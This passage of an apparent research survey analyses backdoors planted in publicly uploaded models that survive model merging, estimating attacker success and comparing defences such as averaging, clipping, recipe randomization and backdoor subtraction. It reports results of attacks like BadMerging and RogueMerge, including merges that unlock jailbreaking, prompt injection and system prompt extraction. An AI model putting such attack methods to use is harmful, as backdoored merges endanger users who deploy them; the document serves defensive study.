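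The data cannot show how often people merge one merged model directly with another, because the analysis counts successive merges as a single step. The analysis also follows only the most downloaded parent of each merge, so it misses other routes by which a component could have entered the merge.

When Bin Adil and Aamir compared AlphaMonarch-7B with Monarch-7B and two unrelated candidates, they assigned Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. A backdoor that had entered Monarch-7B at a coefficient of 0.36 would therefore have reached AlphaMonarch-7B at about 0.36 too, unless later training weakened it. The earlier example of chained merges assumed that the coefficient halves at every generation, so it was pessimistic for the attacker.

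Horwitz and colleagues found that half of the models with descendants have fewer downloads than their descendants combined. Merged language models had about 30% more influence, measured by descendants' downloads, than unmerged models with the same parent. This does not show that merging caused the difference, since people may merge models that were already more promising.

Some of that popularity comes from quantized copies, which are easier to run. Of these copies, 99.41% have no recorded descendants, so many people who use a merge may be running a quantized version of it. How well backdoors survive quantization after merging is still unknown.

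Deleting a malicious upload would not remove its task vector from the models built on it. Of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer on Hugging Face, although later models still referred to them. One deleted image-generation model still had 3,038 such references.

### Merges that companies make of their own models

Many merges give outsiders no chance to contribute a model. Hitit and colleagues note that organisations often accumulate dozens of models fine-tuned for particular purposes, which they could combine. If a company trained all of these models itself, a model uploaded by a stranger cannot become a merge partner. An attacker would need an insider or a way to tamper with the training data, and would face quite different unknowns.

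Some models that look like merges have no partners. MergeKit's passthrough method stacks layers, and Goddard and colleagues describe it as the first step in making SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer used it to extend a 32-layer model to 48 layers. "Passthrough" is one of the keywords in the January 2025 count, so that count may include such models.

The medical merge by Goddard and colleagues used public models, but both came from established research groups. Someone who prefers models from such groups would pass over an anonymous upload however well it scored. However, Zhang and colleagues point to commercial services that merge specialised models for customers. These services could bring public uploads into companies that would not have looked for them.

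Hugging Face data cannot show how much merging each group does. Horwitz and colleagues believe that private repositories hold many more models than public ones. If most merging happens in private repositories and mainly uses in-house models, an attacker could reach a smaller share of merges than the public counts suggest.

### From upload to harm

A backdoor in a public model does harm only if four things happen. Someone has to choose the model for a merge, the backdoor has to survive, people have to use the merged model, and an input with the trigger has to reach it. The chance of harm from one potential merge is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

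chance of harm = P(chosen) × P(survives) × P(used) × P(trigger arrives)

The numbers in this table are purely illustrative:

| Case | Chosen | Survives | Used | Trigger arrives | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 90% | 20% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Backdoor half as likely to survive | 5% | 45% | 20% | 10% | 0.045% |
| Little-known upload | 0.1% | 90% | 20% | 10% | 0.0018% |
| Very popular upload | 50% | 90% | 20% | 10% | 0.9% |
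| Attacker can easily deliver the trigger | 5% | 90% | 20% | 50% | 0.45% |

The attack papers mainly measure whether the backdoor survives merging, because they assume that someone will choose the uploaded model. Zhang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues do check that the upload performs well on its advertised task. A model must perform well to be chosen, but thousands of models that perform well are never merged.

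Survival is also the factor with the least room to rise. Raising it from 90% to 100% would increase the chance of harm by only a ninth. In the table, the gap between a little-known upload and a very popular one is 500-fold, but it could easily be larger or smaller because nobody has measured it.

An attacker who knows that people tend to merge two or three versions of the same base model, in roughly equal shares, can better design a backdoor to survive the merge. The strongest published attacks have little left to gain from this knowledge. It would help an attacker with an ordinary backdoor more, since the backdoor might survive an equal merge of two models but fail in a merge of five. Knowing people's habits doesn't much help either attacker get their model chosen, except by showing which base models and skills are in demand.

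Delivering the trigger can also be difficult. If a company runs the merged model privately, an outsider cannot prompt it directly and would have to place the trigger in a document or web page that the model will read. A common trigger word such as "Magic" would sometimes reach the model by chance, but ordinary users would see the strange output and might report it. Jailbreaking does not have this problem in the same form, because anyone who wants a forbidden answer can supply the prompt.

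The chance of harm from a single merge understates the risk from a popular upload. Suppose people choose one malicious model for 20 merges, and the other three probabilities are 90%, 20% and 10%. Each merge then has a 1.8% chance of leading to harm, and the chance that at least one does is about 30%. This assumes that the merges succeed or fail independently, which overstates the risk if the attacker cannot deliver the trigger to any of them. Still, most of the total risk probably comes from the few uploads that become popular.

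Two incidents show that a misleading upload can attract attention before anyone checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Reflection-70B, which its promoters marketed as a breakthrough in September 2024. Other developers then compared its weights with those of existing models and found the claims unsupported. A few months earlier, people discovered that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another model. Both discoveries depended on someone with the right skills choosing to spend time checking.

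Those incidents were about where a model came from and how good it was, not about backdoors. The success rates in the attack papers come from merges the researchers did themselves, so those rates cannot show whether anyone has used such an attack outside research.

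## What the person merging can do with the attacker's ignorance

The person merging the models acts after the attacker has committed to a set of weights. Merging alone works so well against ordinary backdoors that researchers have proposed it as a way to remove them.

### Merging as a way to remove backdoors

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged backdoored text classifiers with other models of the same architecture. The classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and each of the five backdoored models had a different trigger, such as rare words or an inserted sentence. Averaging with one clean model cut the success rate of the inserted-sentence attack from 100% to 34.7%. Averaging all five backdoored models, with no clean model, cut it to 4.0% and left the other four attacks with success rates of 17.3% to 48.6%. These figures overstate the backdoors'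 remaining effect, because a clean model also gives the attacker's answer by mistake on 3.8% to 41.4% of the same inputs. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

The protection was weaker when the attacker had trained for longer than the partner. When the backdoored model was trained for nine passes through the data and the clean one for three, their average still gave the attacker's answer 67.3% of the time, so equal coefficients don't guarantee that both models influence the merge equally.

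This result is much more limited against attacks designed for merging. In the *Backdoor Vectors* merges of ten CIFAR100 models, an ordinary backdoor worked on 0.2% of pictures, while the paper's combined backdoor worked on 97.2%. Combining backdoors even raised the ordinary fixed patch's success rate to 12.2% on CIFAR100 and 29.5% on ImageNet100.

Image generators show a similar split. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) averaged pairs of diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. Plain averaging left no working backdoor in 10 of 14 merges, but the *BadMerging* attack succeeded 48% to 100% of the time in three. In two of those three, the merged model's ordinary pictures were also ruined, so anyone who looked at a few samples would have rejected the model. These two models had a Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated pictures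 differ from real ones, of about 430, compared with less than 50 for the other plain merges on that dataset.

### Smaller coefficients for untrusted models

A person merging models can give smaller coefficients to the uploads they trust less. The defence in *DiffSafeMerge* does this automatically, part by part. It disturbs the inputs in fixed ways, estimates which parts of each upload react suspiciously, and reduces their contribution without giving the freed weight to another upload. It uses the largest reduction that raises the error on a few clean pictures by at most 2%. No attack succeeded in any of the 21 conditions tested.

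In one merge with a *BadMerging* backdoor, the attack still worked every time with the shrinking at half strength. It worked 0.7% of the time at three-quarters strength and never at full strength. Someone who shrinks an upload slightly too little may therefore gain almost no protection.

Shrinking every contribution by the same factor also stopped the attack in that merge and gave slightly better pictures, so scoring the parts may not be necessary. But the trusted base model made equally good pictures on its own. The merge had no useful skill to lose, so this test can't show how much skill a smaller coefficient would remove.

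Lowering the coefficient weakens the upload's skill along with the backdoor, as Yuan and colleagues found. For a merger who wants the skill, a sensible approach is to lower the coefficient in steps and stop when the score on that skill starts to fall noticeably. This can work because skills tend to survive a lower coefficient better than ordinary backdoors do.

An attacker who trains on worst-case merges can also prepare for small coefficients. *RogueMerge* did not test its attack at coefficients below 0.25, so the best evidence on whether smaller ones would stop it comes from norm clipping, discussed below.

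### More partners

Arora and colleagues also merged the backdoored film-review model with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. The table gives the range across the possible partners.

| Clean partners | Rare-word attack (%) | Inserted-sentence attack (%) | Accuracy, rare-word model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| one | 78.0–99.5 | 23.9–99.4 | 91.3–91.7 |
| two | 22.3–53.8 | 6.2–30.5 | 91.0–91.4 |
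| three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 91.1 |

Each extra partner also reduced the attacker's coefficient, from 1/2 to 1/4, so the table shows the combined effect of dilution and interference. But dilution cannot explain the wide range of results with a single partner, because the coefficient was 1/2 in every case. A partner trained on Amazon reviews cut the inserted-sentence attack to 23.9%, while one trained on IMDB film reviews left it at 99.4%. The choice of partner can therefore matter as much as the number of partners.

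In this test, merging with three partners lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points. Partners for different tasks can reduce it much more, as Ilharco and colleagues found in their eight-task merges.

Adding partners from strangers also raises the chance of including a malicious model. If 1% of candidate uploads carried a backdoor built to survive merging, 3% of three-model merges and 9.6% of ten-model merges would include at least one. The dilution from extra partners easily outweighs this risk for ordinary backdoors, but it may not for backdoors made with worst-case training. In *RogueMerge*, going from four merged tasks to five cut jailbreaking success by only about a tenth, while adding a fifth upload raises the chance of including a malicious one by about a quarter. The person merging can avoid this risk by training the extra partners themselves, but that requires the data and computing that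 merging was meant to save.

### Unusual and random recipes

An unusual merge method protects the person merging only if the attack depends on the common methods. The *RogueMerge* attack worked under all six methods in its tests, but nobody has tested it against methods that differ more from those six, such as layer stacking.

Choosing the recipe at random gives a different kind of protection. Suppose a merger has two equally useful methods, A and B, and an attacker can prepare for either or for both. The success rates here are invented:

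| Attack prepared for | Merger uses A | Merger uses B | Merger tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B only | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the person merging always uses method A and the attacker knows it, the attacker prepares for A and succeeds 90% of the time. If the person merging instead tosses a coin after the upload to choose between A and a second method, the attacker does best by preparing for both and succeeds 80% of the time. The coin toss would reduce success to 50% only if no attack worked well under both methods.

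Worst-case training aims for the bottom row. *RogueMerge* already trains on randomly drawn coefficients, so a merger who draws from the same range creates the conditions the attack was trained for. To do better, the merger would have to include recipes that defeat the attack, such as very small coefficients, and accept a less useful model whenever one of them is drawn. Always using such a recipe would be safer, so randomizing offers only a compromise between safety and usefulness.

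Randomness that preserves a model's ordinary abilities may also preserve backdoors, as the *RogueMerge* backdoor's survival under DARE suggests. Rougher randomness can reduce image quality. In the *DiffSafeMerge* test case, shrinking randomly chosen parts by a matched amount stopped the attack in all three draws, but the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) ranged from 56 to 95, compared with 57 for the full defence.

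A person who draws a merge recipe that performs poorly will want to draw again. In *RogueMerge*, merges with a malicious model scored higher than clean ones, so redrawing and choosing by score could favor the recipes that give the attacker's model the most weight. Setting a minimum score in advance and keeping the first draw that meets it would limit this effect.

### Secrecy about the recipe

Keeping the recipe secret doesn't reduce the merged model's performance, but it is a weak defence against the best attacks. These attacks are designed for an attacker who doesn't know the recipe, so their published success rates already apply to a secret recipe. Knowing the partners barely helped the *BadMerging* attacker, so hiding them would do little to weaken that attack. Secrecy would do more to hinder an attacker with an ordinary backdoor, who could otherwise use the coefficient to work out how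 strong the backdoor has to be.

Relying on a hidden recipe also breaks Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A single leak of the recipe ends the protection. Someone who reuses the recipe can also reveal it by publishing a merged model, because outsiders can often recover the coefficients from the weights.

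If the person merging draws the recipe at random after the attacker's upload, the attacker can know the whole procedure, including the range of possible recipes, and still not know the result, which acts as the key. Learning the result afterwards doesn't help with the next merge if that merge uses a new draw. The person merging can therefore publish the full recipe once the model is finished. People who later discover a malicious upload need the list of partners to find out which merges contain it.

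Choosing a merge recipe at random and keeping the choice secret gives no protection if the backdoor survives every recipe that might be chosen.

*DiffSafeMerge* follows Kerckhoffs's principle and allows the attacker to know the base model, the merge rule, the coefficients and the defence. An attack designed with knowledge of the scoring method never succeeded, but the paper tested this only narrowly.

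### Subtracting a backdoor direction

Some defences change the merge without knowledge of the trigger, the target or the malicious upload. *Backdoor Vectors* proposes that the person merging create their own backdoor and subtract it. They train one model on clean data and another on the same data with a simple trigger, such as a white square. The difference between the two models' weights is a backdoor vector, a multiple of which they subtract from the merge.

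This can work against an unknown attack only if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways. Attacks whose patch exploits weaknesses of the base model do change them in similar ways. Backdoor vectors from *BadMerging* had average cosine similarities with one another of 0.60 on CIFAR100 and 0.72 on ImageNet100. Their average similarities to vectors from a fixed patch were 0.50 and 0.67.

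The table shows results for merges of one malicious model and nine clean models for the same task. In the second defence, the person merging uses a wave-like pattern as their trigger.

| Attack and dataset | No defence (%) | White square subtracted (%) | Wave pattern subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadMerging*, CIFAR100 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 16.6 |
| *BadMerging*, ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
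| Combined backdoors, CIFAR100 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 89.2 |
| Combined backdoors, ImageNet100 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Accuracy fell by less than half a point in all these cases, but the defence barely affected the strongest attack. In a retest on six different tasks, *From Parameters to Feature Space* found that subtraction reduced average accuracy much more, from 63.6% to 42.9%, while cutting *BadMerging*'s success from 98.4% to 64.2%. One likely reason is that nine clean models for the same task can repair the damage from subtraction, while a merge of different tasks has only one model for each.

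### Correcting features

*From Parameters to Feature Space* chooses its correction by the effect on the model's features. It starts from the finished merge and 10,000 general pictures. The method separates directions in feature space that help to identify a picture's class from directions that don't. It then learns a disturbance that moves features strongly along the unhelpful directions, as a trigger might, and trains a correcting model to classify the disturbed pictures properly. The last step blends the correcting model into the merge:

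purified weights = base weights + (1 − α) × merged task vector + α × correcting task vector

When the person merging set α between 0 and 1, *BadMerging*'s success rate fell from 98.4% to 0.5%. Dilution by the factor 1 − α is unlikely to explain the drop, because the attack's trigger is designed to work at any coefficient from 0 to 1.

Average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.7%. Accuracy on CIFAR100 hardly changed, but it fell by 16.5 points on satellite images and by almost 10 on traffic signs. A person merging models who cares most about either of the last two tasks could find the loss too large.

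The paper also tested an attacker who knows how the defence works and trains against it. The attack succeeded 99.96% of the time without the defence and 2.4% with it. This test is stronger evidence than one against old attacks, though the designers of the defence also designed the attack. All the experiments used image models, and none covered *RogueMerge*.

### Clipping, fine-tuning and distillation

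Norm clipping limits the length of each task vector. If an upload's task vector has length 2 and the limit is 1, the person merging halves every entry, so a coefficient of 0.3 acts like 0.15. They can therefore reduce coefficients without deciding whom to trust.

*RogueMerge* tested clipping and two kinds of retraining against its own attacks. Fine-tuning trained the attacker's model further on clean data before the merge. Distillation trained it to imitate a smaller model. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the merged model's average score as a percentage of the base model's in brackets. The clean row averages the published results over the same mix of prompts.

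| Treatment | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean merge | 0 (123) | 33.7 (123) | 14.5 (123) | 7 (123) |
| Attack, no defence | 99.3 (132) | 49 (133) | 69.8 (128) | 78 (129) |
| Length limit 1.5 | 80 (130) | 45.3 (128) | 46.5 (117) | 67.7 (126) |
| Length limit 1.0 | 40.5 (123) | 44 (128) | 40.3 (115) | 68.3 (126) |
| Length limit 0.5 | 0 (112) | 36.7 (121) | 29.5 (114) | 66 (112) |
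| Fine-tuning | 98.3 (132) | 49 (134) | 58.3 (128) | 77.3 (128) |
| Distillation | 59.8 (130) | 45 (135) | 65.5 (126) | 74 (128) |

Clipping enough to remove the backdoor completely lowers the merged model's usefulness score from 132 to 112, a loss that *RogueMerge* calls prohibitive. A clean merge scores 123, so the loss is 11 points by that comparison. The other nine points come from a malicious model that the attacker trained to merge well, and losing them leaves the merger no worse off than if every upload had been honest. At a limit of 1.0, clipping removes only those nine points and more than halves the backdoor's success. Even with the backdoor completely removed, the merged model scores 12% above the base model, which some people would accept for a model that handles untrusted input.

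The tightest clipping limit cut the attack's gain in prompt injection success over a clean merge from about 15 points to three, although *RogueMerge* describes prompt injection as largely unaffected by clipping. System prompt extraction, however, resisted clipping. The loss of usefulness is clearer for jailbreaking, where even the loosest limit left the merged model less useful than a clean merge.

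The person merging would have to clip clean uploads too, and *RogueMerge* gives no scores for clipped clean merges, so the effect of routine clipping on their performance is unknown. Still, the backdoor's disappearance shows that worst-case training does not protect an attack at every strength.

Fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoor, even with more passes through the data. Distillation cut the backdoor's success by about 40% with little downside, but had less effect on the other attacks. Nobody has reported combining distillation with moderate clipping, which would be a natural next test.

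### Testing the upload and the finished merge

None of these measures is reliable enough to replace testing, and a test of the upload alone can miss a backdoor that appears only after merging. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, malicious uploads refused every harmful request, with or without the trigger, but merged models complied with 86% to 96% of those that contained it. A detector of suspicious inputs scored 50% to 57% on the uploads and 94% to 100% on the merged models, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

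The researchers gave that detector inputs containing the real trigger, which the person merging would not have. The result therefore supports running a detector while the merged model is in use, in addition to testing before release. It does not show that the person merging can find an unknown trigger in advance.

Attacks without triggers are easier to find. *RogueMerge*'s standard jailbreaking attack raised compliance from 14.5% to 69.8%, a difference that a few dozen public jailbreaking prompts would reveal. To find the source, the person merging can rebuild the merge several times, leaving out a different upload each time, and compare the results. Merging takes little compute, so most of the effort goes into running the tests. If the model will later be fine-tuned or quantized, the version to test is the one people will use.

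Testing only the finished merge would miss backdoors that dilution has disabled but a later merge with another descendant of the same upload could reactivate. If the person merging tests the upload itself and finds a backdoor, they can leave the upload out and warn others who might use it at a larger coefficient.
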